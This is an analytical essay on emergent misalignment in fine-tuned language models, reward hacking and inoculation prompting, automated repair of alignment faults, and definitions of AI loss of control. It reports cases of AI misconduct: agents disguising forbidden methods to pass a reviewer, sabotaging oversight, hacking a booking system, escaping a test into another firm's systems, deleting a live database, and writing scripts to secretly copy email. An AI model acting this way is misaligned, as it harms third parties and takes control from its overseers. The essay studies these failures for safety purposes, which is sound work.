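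The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, while weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining text. When fine-tuning then rewards bad code or bad advice, strengthening a malicious character is an easy way to make such answers more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other traits. On this account, training on bad code that the user asked for does little damage because an ordinary helpful assistant would write it too.

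In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models by strengthening single features, and could also bring misaligned models back to nearly normal. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

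Wang and colleagues took the model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the share to 0.5%. Some of the other bad behaviour they measured remained slightly above its original level even after 180 steps. They warn that light fine-tuning may not correct other kinds of misalignment.

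Developers may be able to prevent the problem as well. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, when the models had nearly learned the intended task. Stopping early eliminated it and kept 93% of task performance on average. Betley and colleagues had concluded that early stopping would not help, because the different model they studied was still improving at the task as its misalignment grew. The findings conflict less if a developer can accept slightly worse performance. When Schreiber and Goldstein used medical data, however, early stopping prevented untruthful answers from spreading in only 67% of cases.

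### Misalignment from reward hacking

The insecure-code experiments used deliberately chosen bad examples, but in reinforcement learning a model can find bad behaviour by itself. It attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might produce one that recognises the grader's tests and returns the expected answers, but is useless for anything else. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as more than a collection of local bugs in large models, though researchers long regarded it as a theoretical curiosity.

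Wang and colleagues found that models which learned to cheat on real programming problems also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, even though they scored 0% on the researchers' main test for misalignment.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported broader misalignment in models that had learned to reward hack in a realistic training pipeline. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes one remedy tested in that study, ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. It reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

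The other remedy, inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, then leave that instruction out when they deploy it. The model may still cheat during training, but cheating is now compatible with being an obedient assistant, so training is less likely to strengthen a malicious character. Anthropic has begun using the technique to train its Claude models.

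*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicates this result in a simple open-source environment. Reward hacking again increased misalignment, and inoculation prompting reduced it. Training in environments that were harder to cheat in also reduced it. The researchers tried training the model on synthetic documents meant to implant a belief that would have the same effect as the inoculation prompt. Tests of the model's behaviour suggested that it had acquired the belief, but the misalignment still spread.

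Inoculation can also leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they later gave the model an innocent instruction that described it as a truth-seeking AI, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so.

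In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then repeated the inoculation instruction while asking it unrelated questions. Its answers were misaligned 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. For a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, including written-out reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Inoculation may have worked better for Anthropic's models partly because they learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself.

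### Automated repair of ten known faults

Correction has to be fast as well as successful if it is to keep up with new models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on correcting ten known faults in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. For each fault, five agents searched the literature, proposed training methods, tested them for about 30 minutes on a single processor and shared their results.

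"Mitigated" has a precise meaning here. Each fault had three to five public benchmarks, and on each one Chen and colleagues calculated

share of the gap closed = (score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The researchers rejected methods that significantly worsened performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They tested the best methods on a benchmark hidden from the agents, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and with Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

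For all ten faults, the top method did better on the hidden benchmark than no training did. In the Petri audits, the selected methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison. Anthropic reports that for deception the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because their figure is the best of many attempts, while the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

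An early trial on a much stronger model was also promising. Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on these examples, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for this audit.

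Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Usually an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in a few cases it disguised a forbidden method to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result.

The version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's more cautious title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which is fair, since every fault had a name and several tests before the agents began. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents would have nothing to work on without a benchmark for the fault.

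### Control by foresight and control by correction

People can control a system by foresight, predicting what it will do and preventing the unwanted part, or by correction, watching what it does and changing it when it goes wrong. Foresight failed for emergent misalignment, but correction did much better. Betley and colleagues first reported the problem in February 2025, and four months later Wang and colleagues had a plausible explanation and a repair. So a disposition that nobody predicted may still be removable. But correction works only if someone notices the fault, the harm done in the meantime is tolerable, and the repair holds outside the tests.

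Researchers can take a long time to notice unintended behaviour, even when they are looking for it. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on examples where the user asked for insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and also found almost none when they asked the usual questions. But when they presented the questions as material for a class, as in the training data, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The figure for the older GPT-4o was 0.3%, so a developer who had checked that model thoroughly could still have missed the problem in GPT-4.1.

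In these experiments, the harm before correction was limited to unpleasant text in a laboratory. Developers can learn from a fault before it does serious harm if they find it during testing, or if it first appears in use as a small, reversible mistake. This is less likely with an agent that can delete files or send money, because its first failure may be irreversible, and correcting the model afterwards would not undo it. The misalignment that persisted on Anthropic's agent tests is therefore more worrying than the same amount would be in a chatbot.

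The evidence on whether repairs last is mixed. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the quick repair with up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The repaired GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they asked it to format its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the original training data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 4,000 misaligned answers.

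Mixing good and bad examples from the start concealed much more of the misalignment. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the Python instruction, it did so 25% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 43% of the time. This result is more troubling for developers because their training data normally comes from many sources and may contain a few bad examples among many good ones.

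Other studies suggest that a repair may depend on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct misalignment almost immediately, but the researchers traced most of this effect to differences in answer length. After correcting for length, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested a repair that removes a pattern associated with misalignment from the model's internal activity. Removing a pattern taken from the model's own fine-tuning reduced misalignment, but removing one taken from a copy trained on different bad data increased it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

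Correcting a fault therefore takes some foresight, because the developer has to test the model in a setting where the fault appears, even without having predicted the fault itself. Dubiński and colleagues think that someone who does not know which training data were bad is unlikely to guess the right setting.

Looking inside the model may help with this. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though their ordinary test still showed no misalignment. It was also more active in the reward-hacking model, which had passed the same test. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Both methods give warning of a kind of fault that researchers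 had already discovered. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a relatively easy case and that unknown misbehaviour may be harder to uncover.

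## What control is, and the degrees of losing it

Whether people can control what they cannot predict depends on what counts as control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticises most of the accounts it reviews for describing the loss of control or oversight of an AI system without explaining what people had before they lost it. Some writers reply that people never had control and so cannot lose it, a claim that is hard to assess without a definition of control.

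### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of states, any of which would satisfy them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever they do, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because they won by chance. Achieving a goal reliably can still allow for some failures, since an engineer who aims to keep a machine running 95% of the time can do so even if it sometimes stops.

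On this definition, control is the ability to get what one wants, and power over any particular thing is only a means to it. For example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook it will still go hungry. People can therefore lose control without an AI system gaining any. If courts receive large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence, judges become less able to reach sound verdicts, even though no machine has taken over their work.

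Chin and colleagues give four conditions for being in control, which they illustrate with a delivery company:

- The company must be able to set goals and change them. If a road closes, it has to find another route or another means of transport.
- It needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again to see what has changed.
- It needs requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in its way.
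- The goals of its parts must be sufficiently aligned with its own. A driver's wish to learn the guitar is irrelevant if he practises after work, but his wish to arrive on time matters a great deal.

The earlier worries about machines fit into this scheme. Wiener's operators have a faulty control loop because they learn too late that they should use their off switch. Emergent misalignment is a failure of goal alignment, and when a developer's tests do not detect it, sensing has also failed.

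Nobody meets the four conditions perfectly, yet people still control cars and companies. Chin and colleagues point out that no system has a response to every possible disturbance, and that anyone who delegates work gives up some power over how it is done.

The definition's weakness is that the people who set a goal also judge what is plausible and reliable, so someone could stay in control by wanting less. Chin and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who, after many rejections, decides to claim unemployment benefits instead. They regard it as a failure when people replace good, attainable goals with worse ones, but applying that test requires an independent view of which goals are worse. This matters for AI because people who gradually hand over decisions may also gradually stop wanting to make them.

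### Ashby's law

W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, published the condition of requisite variety as a law in 1956. Suppose a controller faces six possible disturbances and has two possible responses, A and B. The letters in the table are the outcomes.

| Disturbance | Outcome of response A | Outcome of response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d |
| 2 | b | e |
| 3 | c | f |
| 4 | d | a |
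| 5 | e | b |
| 6 | f | c |

Within each column, every disturbance leads to a different outcome, so two responses can produce any given outcome for at most two disturbances. Six disturbances therefore lead to at least 6 ÷ 2 = 3 different outcomes, whatever policy the controller follows. The best policy here is to answer disturbances 1 to 3 with A and 4 to 6 with B, which always gives a, b or c. The controller can get outcome a only against disturbances 1 and 4, and would need at least six responses to get it every time. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

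Variety covers strength and timing as well as the number of options. In Chin and colleagues' example, a heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. They also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. A powerful heater set never to run at full power is no better in a blizzard than a weak one, and Ashby's law applies to the responses a system will actually use.

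People may be able to control an AI system even if it has far more possible actions than they have responses. In the table, two responses are enough if outcomes a, b and c are all acceptable. The law assumes that the same response to different disturbances gives different outcomes, which is not always true. Cutting the power to a computer stops a program whatever it was about to do, so the column for that response would have the same letter all the way down. But this works only if the program has not already done something irreversible or copied itself to another computer.

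### Who decides

Yampolskiy distinguishes between four types of control by imagining a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does | What the car decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway | Almost nothing |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder | Where and when to stop |
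| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the first rest stop | What the passenger wants |
| Delegated | Stops at a gym without waiting for a command, because it believes a workout would be good for the passenger | Whether to stop, and for what purpose |

The types differ in which decisions the car makes. How much control the passenger has depends on whether those decisions serve the passenger's goals and whether the passenger can overrule them, so the list does not run from most control to least. Under explicit control, the car may obey perfectly and still get the passenger killed. Under implicit control, the car chooses where to stop, and the passenger is more likely to stop and survive, which is presumably what they wanted. Aligned control is better still if the car guesses correctly, but if the passenger has chest pains, driving on to a toilet is worse than stopping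 on the shoulder.

Yampolskiy says that under delegated control the AI is in control, even if it is friendly and knows best. Chin and colleagues' first condition suggests that this depends on whether the person can still change the goal they set. On that view, a passenger who has asked the car to look after their health keeps control if they can still tell it to drive home, but has lost control if they can't, even if their health improves.

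In 2020, Yampolskiy described people's control over assistants such as Siri as explicit. Agents now make many more of the decisions. *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?* (Anadolu, 2026) reports that an Australian man used an agent to get a place in a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed, and cancelled another customer's reservation without that customer's consent to move its user up the waiting list. The user chose the goal, but the agent decided how to achieve it. Whether he was in control depends on whether he wanted a place by any means or only one obtained fairly.

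People who want to keep AI under control also disagree about which of these relationships to aim for. Some researchers concentrate on alignment and others on external control, as The Indian Express (2026) explains in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Researchers who succeed at alignment can let a system decide a great deal, while those who use external control have to restrict what it can do because they do not rely on it to decide well.

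### How severe, and for how long

The most detailed scale for loss of control comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They assess a scenario by its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further damage and to interrupt the harm already under way. This gives three degrees:

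- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though possible, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues do not regard deviations as loss of control at all. They draw the line at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they took from a 2011 risk assessment by the US government. That assessment classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, which they adjusted for inflation. They place each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100 using the formula

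score = 100 × log(damage in dollars) / log(5.5 × 10^14),

so that $550 trillion of damage scores 100 and the threshold scores 62. Each tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict, all four of them ending in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario has the same score on both, and the scale cannot distinguish a disaster that costs billions and ends in a day from one that costs as much over ten years. The scenarios in the literature also don't establish where the threshold should be. The least costly came to $30 billion, more than twenty times the threshold, so a threshold of $10 billion would fit the evidence equally well. People who write detailed scenarios about losing control of AI are interested in catastrophes, so the absence of small incidents from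 their work is weak evidence that small incidents do not count. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries are not exact.

Official definitions of loss of control also set very different standards. The *International AI Safety Report*, a consensus document by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets a high one. Its 2025 edition, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Chin and colleagues cite the 2026 edition for a similar idea. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets a lower standard, referring to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which they might later regain.

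A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US in 2025 has a still broader definition. It covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, operates beyond its intended scope, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". None of the other definitions that Stix and colleagues set out mentions unpredictability, and this one requires the unpredictable behaviour to be harmful. Surprising behaviour alone is therefore not loss of control under any of these definitions.

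In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief is about agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the brief uses "loss of control" for any case in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This definition sets no minimum damage or duration. Bengio co-chairs the panel, so he has led work on two definitions that could classify the same incident differently.

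### Whether a contained incident counts

Stuart Russell counts contained incidents as loss of control. *'Significant loss of control'* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. His example is the same escape, in which he says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the escape would be a deviation unless the damage reached about $1.4 billion. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that AI does not seem to have rapidly become too intelligent for humans to control.

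Russell and Thickstun can both be right, because people may lose control of some agents for a few days without losing it for good. The disagreement with Stix and colleagues is about what to measure. Control is people's ability to direct, constrain or stop a system, whereas the damage a system does also depends on luck and circumstances. A driver whose brakes fail has lost control of the car even if it rolls to a halt in an empty field.

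Stix and colleagues have a practical reason for the higher standard. They worry that officials will stop listening if people call every faulty agent a loss of control. But people can avoid that by saying when an incident is minor. Stix and colleagues also allow that some deviations may be early warnings of worse ones, which is a reason to record that they resemble loss of control. It therefore seems best to use the UN panel's definition to decide whether people have lost control, and severity and persistence to judge how much it matters.

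"Reliably" is the most important word in the definition given by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, because stopping a system once does not prove that people can reliably stop it. The panel therefore finds that halting the 2026 incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable.

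### Three hard cases

The owner of a chess engine often cannot predict or explain its moves. This is not a loss of control under any of the definitions, because the owner wants to win, the engine wins reliably, and anyone can switch it off. Chin and colleagues explicitly allow that someone may control a goal without controlling the smaller goals that lead to it. The surprising moves are part of the engine's value, because it has good replies to positions where the owner has none, and so supplies the variety that the owner lacks. But if the owner wants to lose narrowly to a child and the engine can only play at full strength, the owner does not control the result, even though the engine is working as designed.

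If an agent exceeds its permissions and is stopped within an hour, that would be a loss of control under the senators' bill and, if it did little damage, a deviation for Stix and colleagues. It would not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because the operators had a clear path to regaining control. Under the UN panel's definition, the operators failed to constrain the agent for up to an hour, and whether they could reliably have stopped it depends on how they did so. An alarm that would have gone off in any similar case is good evidence of control, unlike an engineer happening to look at the right log.

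What the agent did before it stopped also matters. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that deleted a live database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and such a deletion takes much less than an hour. Their idea of persistence separates stopping the system from stopping the harm. If an agent releases malicious software, the software may keep spreading long after the agent is shut down. By contrast, Hindustan Times reports that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, which revealed a dangerous tendency but left no harm to contain.

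The last case is a firm that can no longer work without its AI system. The system follows instructions, stays within its permissions and would shut down on command, so the firm seems to meet the UN panel's definition of control. But shutting the system down would bankrupt the firm, so whether the managers are "able" to stop it depends on whether such an option counts. Stix and colleagues' scale is of little help, because nothing has gone wrong yet and because their study excludes the gradual disempowerment of people. They do observe that loss of control may happen gradually, so that nobody can say when it occurred.

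Chin and colleagues' four conditions are more useful for this case. As long as the system works, the firm achieves its goals. But it may have lost variety, because it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work or the remaining staff have lost their skills. It then has no response if the system fails or the supplier withdraws it. Its managers may also be unable to set any goal that the system cannot serve. A firm that depends on electricity is in a similar position in some respects, but its managers can tell at once when the power is off, and they can buy a generator. If nobody at the firm can still judge the system's work, the firm's sensing has failed too, and its dependence has become a loss of control.

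### Control at different levels

A person can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a shepherd cannot direct each sheep at every moment but can move the herd with the help of a dog. In another, a delivery company does not decide how a driver steers or takes out a parcel, yet it can reliably have its parcels delivered on time. Taking over these small decisions would not help the company, because it would lose the driver's ability to respond to things that head office cannot see. Chin and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between variety and enforced alignment. They cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", that people may have to give up some control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one.

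A person can also have complete control and still be harmed by the result. In Yampolskiy's example of explicit control, the passenger commands the car completely but may not survive the journey. The factory in Wiener's example did exactly what its owner specified and ruined him.

Losing control at one level sometimes leads to losing it at a higher level. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who finds the road to the airport blocked. If he takes another route, he has lost control only of his original plan. If he refuses to change it, he misses the flight and loses the holiday. He can keep the higher goal because he notices the problem in time, has an alternative, and is still free to choose it. Operators whose AI agent does something unforeseen are in the same position, as long as they can see what it has done and can contain or replace it. They lose control at the higher level too if the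 agent has tampered with their monitoring or taken over the computers they would use to stop it. Russell's description of the agents inside OpenAI is alarming more for this reason than because nobody foresaw their actions.

The extent of a loss of control also depends on whose control is meant. An operator may regain control of an agent quickly while the firm whose servers the agent broke into spends weeks restoring its own systems.

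The argument that emergence makes AI uncontrollable shifts between these levels of control. Premise 3 is most plausible for single actions, since nobody can choose or approve in advance a move they did not foresee. Premise 4 is about the much higher-level goal of safe and beneficial use. Connecting the two premises requires showing that people who cannot foresee a system's actions will also fail to notice, contain or reverse the ones that matter.

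## Whether what cannot be predicted cannot be controlled

Premise 3 is that nobody can control what they cannot predict. This is nearly a truism if prediction means having a rough idea of what an action will do, because a driver who had no idea what turning the wheel would do could not steer. But the argument from emergence usually relies on much more precise prediction, such as knowing what an AI system will do at every step. Yampolskiy has offered a proof that people can never predict very intelligent systems this precisely.

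### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions that a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. He argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
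3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof refutes the assumption that somebody can predict all of the system's decisions. It therefore shows that some decisions will go unpredicted, but not which ones. Others may still be predictable, just as even a beginner can foresee that a chess master will capture an undefended queen.

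Step 3 also assumes that the person makes the predictions unaided. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, objects that people could in theory predict a chess program's moves exactly by working through its calculations on paper. This would not require skill at chess. The article covers only predictions made without the help of a machine. As with Bedau's simulations, a developer may be able to find out what a system will do by running a copy of it. But the copy must receive the same input as the original, which is hard to arrange for a system that acts in the world, and running a copy of a dangerous system may also be dangerous.

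Yampolskiy limits the result further by accepting that statistical predictions can be better than chance, and that people can usually predict the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without knowing the intermediate steps. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes can be predicted at a coarser level even though there is no shortcut for predicting their detailed behaviour.

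Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible. The proof alone doesn't establish this. If a superintelligence could only choose moves in a game against another computer, nobody could predict its moves, but they would endanger nobody. The conclusion also requires that some of the system's possible actions are harmful and that people cannot rule them out. He does say that most of the infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world are unsafe. That is plausible for a system that can do almost anything, but he gives no argument for it, and how far it holds for a particular system depends on what that system can do.

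### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky and other contributors to Arbital start from the same observation as Yampolskiy and draw a less pessimistic lesson. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to predict its moves to build a program that played better than they did. But they still knew it would try to win, and the better it played, the more confident they could be that it would succeed.

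Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes an observer who becomes less sure of a system's exact actions and more sure of their final outcome. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

A thought experiment shows how an observer can predict the outcome of a chess game without being able to predict the moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the observer estimates how likely it is to play each legal move. An imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer's predictions about the next move are the same for both programs, but the observer should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move that seemed unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but probably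 a good move whose strength the observer missed if Deep Blue does.

The prediction that Deep Blue will win is reassuring only to people who want it to win. Kasparov could have predicted that he would lose to a much stronger program, but the prediction would not have helped him change the result. So an outcome can be predictable and still be out of someone's control. If a highly capable AI system has an aim that conflicts with people's aims, Vingean uncertainty is a reason to expect that the system will achieve its aim.

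Deep Blue's programmers could be confident about its aim because they had written the criterion by which it chose moves. The developers of a neural network reward certain behaviour and then have to find out what they have produced, and cases such as emergent misalignment show that they can be badly wrong about it. Arbital points out that an observer may be surer of an agent's intermediate strategies than of its goals. Someone who found an alien machine efficiently collecting and distributing energy could infer that it served some purpose without knowing which. Predictions about an AI's intermediate strategies are often alarming. Russell, for example, predicts that a capable machine with a fixed objective will acquire resources and resist interference.

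The rules and equipment of chess also make Deep Blue safe, independently of its aim. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be certain that it won't knock the board over. The program can only name a move. An agent with internet access has no such limit, and it may know facts that its operators don't. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Arbital describes an extreme case in which an agent wins by means that people could not have invented and would not understand even if they glimpsed them beforehand. One argument for expecting such cases is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated everything that people in the twentieth could do, although both were equally human.

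### The control of chaos

Physicists used to accept a version of premise 3. Freeman Dyson wrote in a 1988 book that "a chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable". He thought small disturbances could only turn one chaotic motion into another. He was answering the mathematician John von Neumann, who around 1950 had hoped to predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. Dubé and Després (2000), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, write that Dyson's position was the conventional wisdom until 1990.

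A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules but never settles into a repeating pattern, and if tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones. Nobody can measure the starting state perfectly, so long-range prediction fails even when the rules are fully known.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, noticed that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. The system would repeat one of these patterns forever if it were exactly on it, but the slightest error carries it away. The system eventually comes close to any given orbit. A controller can wait for this and then hold the system there by making small changes to an adjustable setting, such as a voltage.

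The logistic map, a simple formula that biologists have used to model populations, shows how this works. Each value of x determines the next:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

When r is 3.9, the values vary chaotically between roughly 0.1 and 0.98. If x were exactly 1 − 1/r, or about 0.744, it would never change. But the slope of the formula at that point is r(1 − 2x) = −1.9, so a small deviation changes sign and nearly doubles at each step. An error of one billionth grows to about one hundredth in 25 steps.

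A controller who can adjust r slightly can cancel the deviation. Near the fixed point, a deviation d becomes −1.9d at the next step if r stays the same. A small change in r changes the next x by x(1 − x) times as much, which is about 0.191 times. To cancel the deviation, the controller must therefore change r by (1.9 ÷ 0.191) × d, or about 9.97d. If the controller acts only when x is within 0.01 of the fixed point, r never has to change by more than 0.1, which is less than 3% of its value.

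The table shows the calculation for a starting value that is 0.01 too high.

| Step | x if r stays at 3.9 | r set by the controller | x with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7536 | 3.9997 | 0.7536 |
| 1 | 0.7242 | 3.8912 | 0.7427 |
| 2 | 0.7790 | 3.8999 | 0.7436 |
| 3 | 0.6715 | 3.9000 | 0.7436 |
| 4 | 0.8603 | 3.9000 | 0.7436 |
| 5 | 0.4687 | 3.9000 | 0.7436 |

The controller does not need to predict where x would have been after a hundred steps without intervention, and it cannot. It needs to measure x, estimate roughly how one small change will affect x at the next step, and act before the deviation has grown. Once the control works, anyone can predict x far into the future. Long-range prediction is therefore a result of control here, rather than a precondition for it as Premise 3 assumes.

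The sensitivity that prevents long-range prediction also makes it possible to control a chaotic system with small adjustments, since these have large effects. Ott and colleagues regard chaos as a possible advantage for a designer. A controller can switch a chaotic system between many orbits with tiny adjustments, whereas a system that settles into a single cycle may need a large and costly alteration. Dubé and Després showed this with the logistic map at r = 3.8. Changing r by no more than 0.1%, they held x in cycles of one, two, four, five and seven steps in turn, for 2,000 steps each. They also list early successes with real systems, including lasers, chemical reactions and convection in fluids.

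The method has limits. The controller has to wait until the system comes close enough to the chosen pattern, and smaller permitted adjustments mean a longer wait on average. It can also choose only among patterns that the system already contains. Ott and colleagues found that weak noise does no harm, but occasional stronger noise knocks the system out of the pattern until the controller can capture it again, so the method fails if this happens often.

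Control also depends on measuring the right thing. In one of Dubé and Després's simulations, a simple form of the method worked well when they measured the system as it crossed a particular plane, but when they measured only the successive peaks of one variable, they quickly lost control and needed a more elaborate form. They write that "a healthy skepticism" has replaced early hopes of controlling the brain with this method.

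The control of chaos refutes premise 3 as a universal claim about detailed, long-range prediction, but it does not show that people can control advanced AI. The logistic map has one variable and one control parameter, and a single measurement reveals its whole state. Nobody has found an equally simple way to correct whatever a large neural network might do.

The same inference arises in discussions of AI, including a debate about pinball. In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by about 244 million, so an initial uncertainty the width of an atom grows to a couple of centimetres, about the size of a disk. Heninger concludes that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence, however great, because a player who cannot predict what will happen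 cannot plan to do consistently well.

In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, several commenters accepted the calculation but rejected the inference drawn from it. Heninger had observed that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it, so it spends little time among the disks. They play well by avoiding the unpredictable part of the machine. A commenter added that faster control, better prediction and more powerful intervention can substitute for one another. For example, the hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fast and fairly unintelligent control systems can confine it.

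This trade-off helps people less when they want to control an AI agent. The plasma's controllers react faster than the plasma escapes, but an agent can act much faster than a person can read a record of its actions. Wiener worried about this difference in speed. Automatic monitors can keep up with an agent, but someone then has to make sure that they detect harm.

### What no checking procedure can do

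Computer scientists have proved that some predictions about programs are impossible in general. Turing showed that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. For example, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever produce a particular output.

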